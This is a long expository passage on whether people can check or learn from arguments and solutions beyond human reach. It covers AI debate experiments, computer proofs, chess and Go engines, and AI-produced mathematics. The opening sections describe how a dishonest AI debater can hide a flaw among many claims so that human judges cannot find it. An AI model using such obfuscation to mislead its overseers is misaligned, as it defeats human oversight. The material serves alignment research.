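Even if people can break an argument into human-sized steps, they may not be able to tell whether it is right. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported this problem in 2020, after using human volunteers to test a method called debate. Two debaters defend different answers to a question and break their arguments into smaller claims until they reach one that a judge can check. The researchers used physics problems and chose judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges couldn't work out the answers themselves.

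The researchers hoped that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the mistake in a dishonest argument. But they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, though neither knew where. For example, suppose the dishonest debater wants to defend a false statement F, and picks another statement A that has an even chance of being true. The debater then claims that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. Together these claims imply F, so one of them must be wrong. The second is wrong if A is true and the first is wrong if A is false, but nobody knows which is the case.

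The debater can split each claim again. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. An honest debater may also need a thousand steps to defend a true answer, and a judge who checks ten of those will find nothing wrong either. To tell the two arguments apart reliably, the judge has to check nearly every claim, which leaves little point in having a debate.

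The same thing can happen with large numbers. Quick tests can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime without revealing any of its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that, apart from 1 and itself, the number has no factors below a certain point and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but may have to factorise the number to find out which. This argument looks suspicious because the debater has visibly turned an easy question into a harder one. Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones, and as far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they had studied. They hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the mistakes, so it is unclear how often a new reader would have found them.

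Hard problems may still have good decompositions. In the example with large numbers, the honest debater has a good argument that the test for primes is reliable. But a false answer can have a decomposition that looks just as good, so being able to follow each step isn't enough to tell whether an answer is right.

Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts are often right to be 90 per cent confident of something even when they can't write out an argument in steps that a layperson could check. A physicist who has seen hundreds of similar problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't. The physicist may be right, but there may be no short list of reasons to show a judge.

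Earlier theoretical work reached more optimistic conclusions because it assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power, so they could always find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, judges can essentially trust only arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full.

### Putting odds on each claim

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, splits the question into claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then chooses one claim to examine further and says whether the estimator's estimate is too high or too low. The prover gains points if right and loses points if wrong, and larger errors by the estimator are worth more points. The debate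 continues with smaller claims until a person judges the last one.

Suppose the prover makes ten claims, and both sides know that one is false but not which. The estimator can give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and says that the figure is too low, it has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 0.9. On average the prover gains nothing, so it no longer benefits from hiding a mistake.

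Suppose an honest prover makes ten claims, all true, and the conclusion depends on every one. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one claim is false, and therefore the conclusion is too, while giving each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each claim, so the prover gains very little by showing that any one estimate is wrong.

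Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small errors about the claims cause only proportionately small errors about the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, up to a sixth of all the studies could be worthless without changing what the majority found. A mathematical proof is usually much less stable, because a single false line can ruin it. An earlier version of the researchers' own main theorem, for example, was wrong because it used a faulty definition of stability, which three of them found and corrected. They suggest that computers could check the mathematical parts of an argument while debaters argue about the rest.

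The guarantee for an honest prover also requires that the prover can answer every question in the decomposition. An expert who can see that an answer is right but can't justify some of the steps may therefore lose. An expert whose only argument is unstable may also lose. The researchers accept this because rejecting some good arguments is safer than accepting bad ones, and their protection against dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability. That protection holds only on average, so a judge can still be wrong about a particular question.

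The method also takes a lot of work. The researchers calculate that each extra claim in a round multiplies the estimator's work by a little more than eight, so the prover can make only a few claims at a time. The number of debates needed for training grows quickly with the number of rounds. With five rounds, getting a useful signal takes on the order of 1,000 debates if an error about the claims can grow fourfold in each round, and 100,000 if it can grow tenfold.

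The researchers prove that a good enough estimator exists, but they don't show that anyone can build one. Their proof constructs it with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every stage, and getting those could take exponentially long. They hope ordinary training will produce an estimator that works about as well, but only experiments can show whether it does.

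## Machine solutions that people cannot follow, and those they can learn from

Experiments in splitting tasks give people a problem and ask them to find the steps. Machines have now solved many problems that people had not, so we can also give people a solution and see what they can do with it. They may be able to check it, summarise why it works, or reuse its idea on another problem, and they can often do one of these without the others.

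### Chess endgame tables

An endgame table gives the result of perfect play by both sides for every chess position with a small number of pieces. Programmers build it backwards, starting with every checkmate position. They then find the positions from which a player can reach one of those in a single move, then the positions where every move by the defender leads to one of these, and continue until no new wins appear. Victor Zakharov and Vladimir Makhnychev finished the first full set of tables for seven pieces, counting both kings, at Moscow State University in 2012.

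There are about 424 trillion such positions. In one of them, a queen and pawn can force checkmate against a rook, bishop and knight, but it takes 549 moves if the defender plays perfectly. Anyone can check a single entry. If the table lists a position as a win in 300 moves, some move must lead to a position that the opponent loses in 299, and no move may lead to a quicker win. But at one position a second, a person would need 13 million years to check them all.

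People have had little success in summarising the longest wins. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of an earlier six-piece table that a grandmaster would be no better at its endings than someone who had learned chess the day before. The pieces seem to wander for hundreds of moves without visible progress.

The rules of chess and the procedure for working backwards fully describe the table and fit on a few pages, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. But a player can't use that description without repeating the whole calculation. A player needs a rule for choosing a good move at the board, and nobody has found one for the longest wins.

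People do learn from smaller tables. In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson built one for queen against rook, which textbooks treated as a routine win for the queen. The grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat the table within 50 moves from a position where 31 were enough, but he failed. He then studied the ending and tried again from another position that was also winning in 31 moves. This time he captured the rook on move 50, just within the limit but still far from perfect play.

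### Proofs with too many cases to read

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

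The first half of the result is easy to check by hand. There are 9,465 triples up to 7,824, so a person given the colouring who checked one triple every ten seconds would finish in a little over a day. The second half is much harder, because there are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers. The researchers split the problem into about a million cases, and a supercomputer ruled out all of them in two days. The full proof takes up about 200 terabytes, and a person reading at an ordinary speed would need roughly 250,000 years to finish it.

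Most of the steps are very simple, like those in this smaller puzzle. The task is to colour each number from 1 to 5 red or blue so that no two numbers of one colour add up to another number of that colour. A number may be added to itself. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4. Then 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. But 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. Starting with 1 as blue fails in the same way, so no colouring works.

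The triples proof therefore has human-sized steps but far too many of them. People can partly explain why the colouring first fails at 7,825. That number is the longest side of seven triples, and whichever colour it gets, one of those triples always ends up all one colour. But the only known argument that this happens for every colouring is the computer's check of all the cases. The proof also doesn't help with three colours, where mathematicians still don't know whether the colouring ever becomes impossible. Heule reused its way of splitting up the search on the addition puzzle with five colours, and showed that the colouring works up to 160 but not 161, with a proof ten times as large.

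The four colour theorem is easier to summarise. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using more than a thousand hours of computer time. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them.
2. That map must contain at least one of a list of more than 1,800 arrangements of countries.
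3. Any map containing one of these arrangements can be shrunk to a smaller map. The smaller map needs only four colours, since the one we started with was the smallest that needs five.
4. A four-colouring of the smaller map can always be turned into a four-colouring of the original, so the original didn't need five colours after all.

People devised this plan, and much of it goes back to Alfred Kempe. In 1879 he published a proof that four colours are enough, which other mathematicians accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake. Heawood also showed that Kempe's idea proves in about a page that five colours are enough. You could not tell from reading the two statements that the proof for four colours needs a computer.

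In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas simplified the proof by cutting the list to 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a proof-checking program verified every step. There is now much less reason to worry about a mistake, but a person still cannot check the individual cases by hand, because the largest arrangements have about 200,000 possible colourings of the countries around them. After fifty years, mathematicians have not accepted any proof that avoids computers.

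### A method short enough to check

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two four-by-four matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting four-by-four matrices into two-by-two blocks and using his method twice, once for the blocks and once inside each block, reduces the total to 49. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a method that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically, and builds on the best ones.

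The saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds when the method is applied to blocks within blocks, reaching about 10 per cent for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns. A computer can check the method immediately by confirming 4,096 equations, each with up to 48 terms. Checking them by hand would be tedious, taking about 23 days without sleep at ten seconds a term, but a person could do it, whereas no person could read the triples proof.

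No one has given a simple reason why 48 multiplications are enough, but people have reused the method anyway. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic used symmetries of the problem to turn the method into a version that needs only fractions instead of complex numbers. They had to understand matrix multiplication very well to do this, but didn't have to know why the method exists.

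Solutions that lack an explanation don't always come from machines. Strassen's method, which a person discovered, also looked like a lucky find. Almost fifty years later, Joshua Grochow and Cristopher Moore showed how to derive it from the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. AlphaEvolve's method may or may not have a similar explanation.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

LeCun's remark that people are bad at chess leaves open how much they could learn from a better player. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title in 2024.

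The researchers selected positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, because these were likely to involve advanced ideas. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines from its search. They looked for a simple pattern in the network's internal numbers that was consistently stronger along the chosen line, or consistently weaker if the idea was to avoid something. They call such a pattern a concept.

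They then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet play that way. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Another test removed 27.1 per cent of the rest for resembling patterns from human games too closely, which left about 17 of every thousand candidates.

The test does not show that 97.6 per cent of AlphaZero's ideas are too hard for people, because the learner was a neural network and the candidates included familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. But the grandmasters saw only a small selection of ideas, which the researchers had good reason to think were teachable.

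Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations beside them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
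| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four improved, but the numbers are small, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The player who started lowest gained most and the one who started highest gained least, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers did make that comparison with the neural network, which learned a concept much faster from examples of that concept than from random positions.

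The players' comments are at least as informative as the scores. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, which provokes the opponent into pushing a pawn to drive it away. AlphaZero then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it. The detour leaves the pawn on a worse square, although it looks like a wasted move. In one variation, this weakness makes a queen sacrifice work three moves after the retreat. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what it achieved. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, and later solved two of four new ones.

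Another concept involved giving up a pawn to gain space. A grandmaster found one of AlphaZero's moves before the lesson, but rejected its move in a later puzzle because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. The researchers suspect that AlphaZero mostly uses familiar ideas but weighs them differently, giving less weight to material and king safety, for example, and more to space and active pieces. If that is right, the program's ideas are easy to put into words, but it is hard to judge when to apply them.

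### How people played Go after AlphaGo

Four grandmasters are too few to show whether a whole profession learns from machines, but there is a long record of professional Go games. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and strong Go programs became available over the next year or so. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the best alternative.

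The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first new move in each game was about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves. After 2016, it was about 0.1 points worse, even though the other moves had improved by about 0.6 points.

Players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues found improvement even in the roughly 60 per cent of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99 per cent of games no longer matched any earlier sequence by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendation, which a memorised sequence wouldn't have prepared them for.

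This is good evidence that people learned something they could apply in new positions. It doesn't show exactly what they learned, or that they could explain it. The study covers only the first 60 moves, and it has no comparison group of professionals who never had access to the programs. Its measure of quality also depends on KataGo's evaluations, which are unreliable in some kinds of position.

People learned about one of those blind spots from another machine. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, and it discovered that KataGo often fails to defend a large ring of its own stones while an opponent slowly surrounds it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the program's games and in 2023 used the trick to beat a top Go program in 14 games out of 15, without computer help during play. People could check this machine's solution, summarise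 it in a sentence and use it themselves.

### AI mathematics in 2026

Games may be unusually good for learning from machines because they have fixed rules and a clear winner. Mathematics is a harder test, and it has a history of premature claims of success. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

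On 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI announced a proof that smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. The problem was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, at a cost of perhaps $6 million to $10 million. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

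Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) mostly believed the proof because the Lean code ran as it should, but they had learned little from the paper. James Maynard of Oxford said it was very hard to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones.

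These complaints are about the writing at least as much as the mathematics. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been close to a solution himself, working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and with AI tools. He rushed out his own related results and told NPR that they weren't well written either, but that the introduction at least contained all the key ideas. So people can summarise an argument about this kind of breakdown, though not necessarily OpenAI's.

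In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match its paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. If so, no computer has checked the proof in the 166-page paper, which a reader might understand after months of work, and the checked proof in the code still has no explanation.

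On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. They came from a test in which the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

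OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. That is about 2 per cent of the total, but it includes only the mistakes that people found almost immediately. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He is more worried about those without Lean proofs, and thinks some of them may contain serious errors.

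Readers disagreed about how clear the manuscripts are. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him, while Hector Pasten in Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said that a senior colleague had tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

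But people have already used some of the results. In an interview with the Financial Times, which 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) summarises in Russian, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had spared him some technical difficulties in his own work. He also said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, and reviewers hadn't finished checking it. Mathematicians often rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read, but they usually assume that somebody has read them.

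In another case, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and other outside researchers noticed that a paper contained more than OpenAI had announced. The paper, about the size of Boolean circuits, also solves a harder problem than the one OpenAI had set, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, a Ukrainian summary of a New Scientist article. The researchers must have understood a good part of the argument to see this.

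The most extreme case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about twelve years of full-time work to read at five seconds a line.

People could check the proof without reading its steps. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, announced a day later that they were fully confident the proof was correct. Dozens of people had run the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement, and several separate programs had checked the logic. People had to judge only whether the one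 statement at the top was right and whether to trust the checkers.

Alpöge adapted an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove the corresponding result in an easier setting, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the result largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built.

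Even Alpöge cannot follow the details. He wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and warned that his account of Claude's part, taken from a machine-written summary, might make no sense. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof. By December, nobody had published a complete account for human readers. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a draft to help colleagues with the methods.

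The proof has a summary a few sentences long and 17 million lines that a computer has checked, but nobody has written a version in between that breaks it into steps people can understand. Such a version might be a few hundred pages of intermediate results, each meaningful to a number theorist. Mathematicians have had only weeks to look for one.

### Whether an explanation exists

Nobody can currently explain the 549-move chess win, the triples proof or much of the Riemann proof. This does not show that they are impossible to explain. Showing that would require ruling out every possible explanation.

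Even when mathematicians can prove that one kind of proof has to be very long, there may be a short explanation of another kind. If six letters go into five pigeonholes, at least one hole must contain two letters, as anyone can see by counting. But in 1985 Armin Haken, Wolfgang's son, showed that proofs of this kind of fact using only resolution, a simple form of logical deduction, need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeonholes.

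The same caution applies to chess. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to find the best move grows exponentially as the board gets larger. The theorem doesn't cover a board of fixed size, so there could still be a usable rule for the 549-move win. There may also be no such rule, just as there may be no shortcut for rule 30, and we can't tell from the table whether one exists.

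Endgame tables and the triples proof came from exhaustive search, which doesn't need general ideas because it can go through every case. AlphaZero can't store every chess position, so its network has to use patterns that apply to many positions, and people can use such patterns too. This might be why people learned more from AlphaZero than from the seven-piece tables. But researchers tend to use exhaustive search on problems for which nobody has found a shorter approach, so the problems themselves could also explain the difference.

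Selection also favours the optimistic side. Language models learn from human papers, and people choose the problems, so it isn't surprising that the Riemann proof extends a human method. The proof is weak evidence of how a mind that had never read human mathematics would have approached the question. AlphaZero is better evidence because it trained without human games. Even so, Schut and colleagues cite earlier research that found human-like chess concepts in its network. This suggests that some human ideas are good enough that any strong player would discover them, at least in a game with simple rules that people invented.

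The opaque examples are a biased sample too. People hear about a 200-terabyte proof because it is so large, while a short, clear argument from a machine soon looks like ordinary mathematics. Recent proofs also haven't had the decades of work in which mathematicians found a simple explanation of Strassen's method and cut the list of cases for the four colour theorem to a third of its length.

A fairer test would be to choose machine proofs at random before anyone has read them, then count how many of those proofs people can explain ten or twenty years later. OpenAI's manuscripts are fairly close to such a sample, but the company chose which ones to publish, and mathematicians may spend most of their effort on the ones that already look readable.

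## How problem difficulty is spread around the human range

Nobody has a list of all the problems that some physical system could feasibly solve, so nobody can count the ones that people can solve. Researchers have guessed how difficulty varies and looked for evidence in the history of mathematics and of game-playing programs. Estimates of the share that people can solve depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check, so the share could be almost anything.

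### An even spread over orders of magnitude

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt studied how to choose between problems of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). In his model, a problem's difficulty is a threshold amount of resources. Spending that much solves the problem completely, and spending less achieves nothing.

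People can estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop. For fusion or Goldbach, they may not know the difficulty even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt suggests that in such cases we should treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, at least over some plausible range. A problem is then as likely to need between 10 and 100 years of work as between 10,000 and 100,000. If the smallest plausible difficulty is *x* and the largest is *y*, the chance of solving the problem with resources *z* is:

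log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

Suppose a problem will take between one year and a million years of work, and each tenfold increase in work within that range is equally likely to solve it. A thousand years of work then gives a 50 per cent chance of solving it, because a thousand is three factors of ten above one and three below a million. Doubling the work from 1,000 years to 2,000 adds five percentage points to that chance, and so does doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000.

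Cotton-Barratt gives some cases where this assumption fails. If a slow, repetitive method is sure to solve a problem using 100,000 units of resources, the difficulty can't be higher than that, and much of the probability is concentrated at that figure. Exhaustive search, which produced the chess endgame tables, is one such method.

The formula describes one person's uncertainty about one problem. Not knowing how many coins a jar contains doesn't imply that jars hold every number of coins equally often. Cotton-Barratt considered whole research fields in a later essay, but applying the formula to all solvable problems needs further justification.

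*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* uses search to explain why problem difficulty might be spread evenly over orders of magnitude. A planner with ten options at every step has to do ten times as much work to look one step further ahead. Difficulty would therefore be spread this way if problems that need two, three or four steps of foresight were equally common, but nobody has shown that they are.

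Problems that nobody chose for their interest don't look evenly spread in difficulty. In *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012), an automatic theorem prover was run on 97,727 logical formulas with up to four variables. It proved or disproved 89,145 of them (91 per cent) in a single step, while a few needed much longer proofs. By contrast, Shannon's count of Boolean functions shows that nearly all of them are about as hard as a function can be. Neither collection is a fair sample of feasibly solvable problems, because the formulas are very short and nothing could feasibly compute most of the functions.

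### A toy calculation

Suppose that feasibly solvable problems are spread evenly over twelve orders of magnitude of difficulty, from 1 to 10¹², and that the weakest people can solve problems up to 10⁵ and the best up to 10⁷. The human range then covers two of the twelve orders of magnitude, or one-sixth of the problems. Everyone can solve the five-twelfths that fall below this range, and no one can solve the five-twelfths above it.

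Each row below the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Everybody can solve | Only some people can solve | Up to 10 times too hard for the best people | More than 10 times too hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 42% | 17% | 8% | 33% |
| Narrower human range (10^6.5 to 10⁷) | 54% | 4% | 8% | 33% |
| Difficulty spread over 24 orders of magnitude | 21% | 8% | 4% | 67% |
| Higher human range (10⁹ to 10¹¹) | 75% | 17% | 8% | 0% |
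| Bell curve centred on 10⁶, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude | 31% | 38% | 15% | 16% |
| Power law: the share of problems harder than *D* is 1/√*D* | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Even spread on an ordinary scale | almost 0% | 0.001% | 0.009% | 99.99% |

The shape of the distribution matters most. In the last row, a problem is as likely to have a difficulty between 1 and 1,000 as between 1,000,001 and 1,001,000. Nine-tenths of all problems therefore have difficulties above 10¹¹, far beyond what anybody can solve. Under the power law, the human range is the same, but everybody can solve almost every problem.

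Measuring difficulty in calculation steps gives less arbitrary limits. A person who does one step a second for 70 years without sleeping completes about 2.2 billion steps, while a machine that does 10¹⁵ steps a second completes about 3 × 10²² in a year. If problems are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude between one step and the machine's total, the person could work through about 42 per cent of them. Eight billion people could work through about 86 per cent if the work always divided perfectly among them.

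All these figures depend on ranking problems in a single order of difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that predictions of an "intelligence explosion" also rely on ranking intelligences along one line. Suppose instead that a problem's difficulty for people is unrelated to its difficulty for a certain machine, and that the machine, like people, can solve problems up to 10⁷ on its own scale. In the original case, it would solve seven in twelve of the problems that no human can, or about 24 per cent of all problems. If people and the machine found exactly the same problems hard, it would solve none of them. We could therefore learn little about other minds from even a reliable figure for the share of problems beyond human reach, unless the yardstick claim were true.

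### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics has the best historical record of difficulty, because mathematicians often publish a conjecture long before anyone proves it. In 2010 New Scientist printed an estimate by Arbesman and Courtland, based on 18 solved problems, of about a 50 per cent chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A reader objected that a sample of solved problems leaves out those that have stayed unsolved the longest.

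Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia. Mathematicians had settled 60 of them, and 84 were still open. The simplest model that fitted the data gave every open conjecture a 1 per cent chance of being settled each year, however old it was. Under this model, conjectures take 100 years to settle on average, and half take more than 69 years.

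In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Asya Bergal also started from conjectures on Wikipedia, and used a method from survival statistics that accounts for problems still unsolved. She found a half-life of 117 years, which corresponds to an average wait of about 169 years. The two studies' results differ considerably, although they used much the same material.

The time it takes to prove a conjecture varies widely. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. Frank Adams's conjecture of 1963 took eight years to prove, André Weil's of 1949 took 24, and Percy Heawood's of 1890, about colouring maps on surfaces such as a doughnut, took 78.

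Hisano and Sornette put the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024 at 41 per cent, which is what a rate of 1 per cent a year gives over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem first appeared in print. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, so at the same rate the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve was only about 11 per cent. Given that figure, it is unsurprising that 2024 passed without a solution.

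A steady rate of 1 per cent a year could come from two very different spreads of difficulty. All conjectures could be equally hard, with luck deciding when each is solved, if mathematicians put the same effort into each one every year. But the number of conjectures in the sample grew by about 2 per cent a year, roughly in step with the world's population, and the number of mathematicians probably grew at least as fast. If effort doubles every 35 years, each halving of the number of open conjectures takes about four times as much effort as the last. That is roughly the power law in the table, under which difficulty varies enormously. Nobody recorded how much work went into each conjecture, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

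Hisano and Sornette acknowledge other weaknesses. Three more complicated formulas fitted about as well as the simple one, and half a dozen solved conjectures didn't fit it. The sample also seems to lack many conjectures that lasted between a few years and a few decades, because only stubborn or important ones become famous enough for a list. They concluded that the data were too sparse, and mathematics had changed too much, for a meaningful measurement of mathematicians' productivity.

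The more basic bias is in which problems people pose. A conjecture gets into the record only if somebody can state it, finds it interesting and sees some hope of progress. This probably removes most problems that are far too hard for people, as well as the easy ones that nobody bothers to write down. Simon similarly suggested that people may overlook systems they can't take apart. A list of conjectures will therefore contain many problems near the edge of human ability even if hardly any solvable problems lie there.

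A problem can also stay open because few people have worked on it. According to Scientific American, language models' help with the problems Erdős left behind has mostly been "a kind of souped-up literature search". In many other cases, models combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with mathematicians. In at least two cases, a model found an original proof with little human input. For decades, some of the "open" problems may have been easy for anyone who had read the right papers.

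### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argues in *My Childhood Role Model* that people greatly exaggerate how wide the human range of intelligence is. In everyday life, the scale seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He draws a longer line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and the last two almost touching. When he showed this line at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far off to the right.

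Yudkowsky argues mainly from anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences between them. A chimpanzee's brain differs much more from either. He also thinks the human brain is badly designed for science, since it needs trillions of connections to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. That is a good reason to think better designs are possible, but it doesn't establish where they would fall on the scale of intelligence.

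The line has no units, so it could represent differences in brain design, in what people can do, or in the work needed to build a machine with the same abilities. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, treats these separately and argues that people differ widely in performance even though their brains are nearly identical. William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100.

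These gaps are real, but large differences in output can come from small differences in ability. If someone is a third better than a colleague at each of eight stages of research, and these advantages multiply, they will be about ten times as productive. The Putnam comparison has another problem, because a student who scores zero may still understand most of the mathematics in a solution.

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) considers the argument that AI will cross the human range very quickly because human brains are so alike. Grace answers that breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to build. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so we should expect people to vary in ability however hard it is to improve on the human brain. A brain-dead person's brain may have much the same architecture as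 a living person's, yet nobody would conclude that an AI as capable as the brain-dead person was almost as capable as the living one.

*10 quick takes about AGI* also calls the human range wide, measuring intelligence by the ability to rearrange matter and energy as one wishes. That measure depends heavily on tools, money and other people's cooperation, so a mediocre engineer with a construction company can rearrange far more matter than a brilliant engineer without one.

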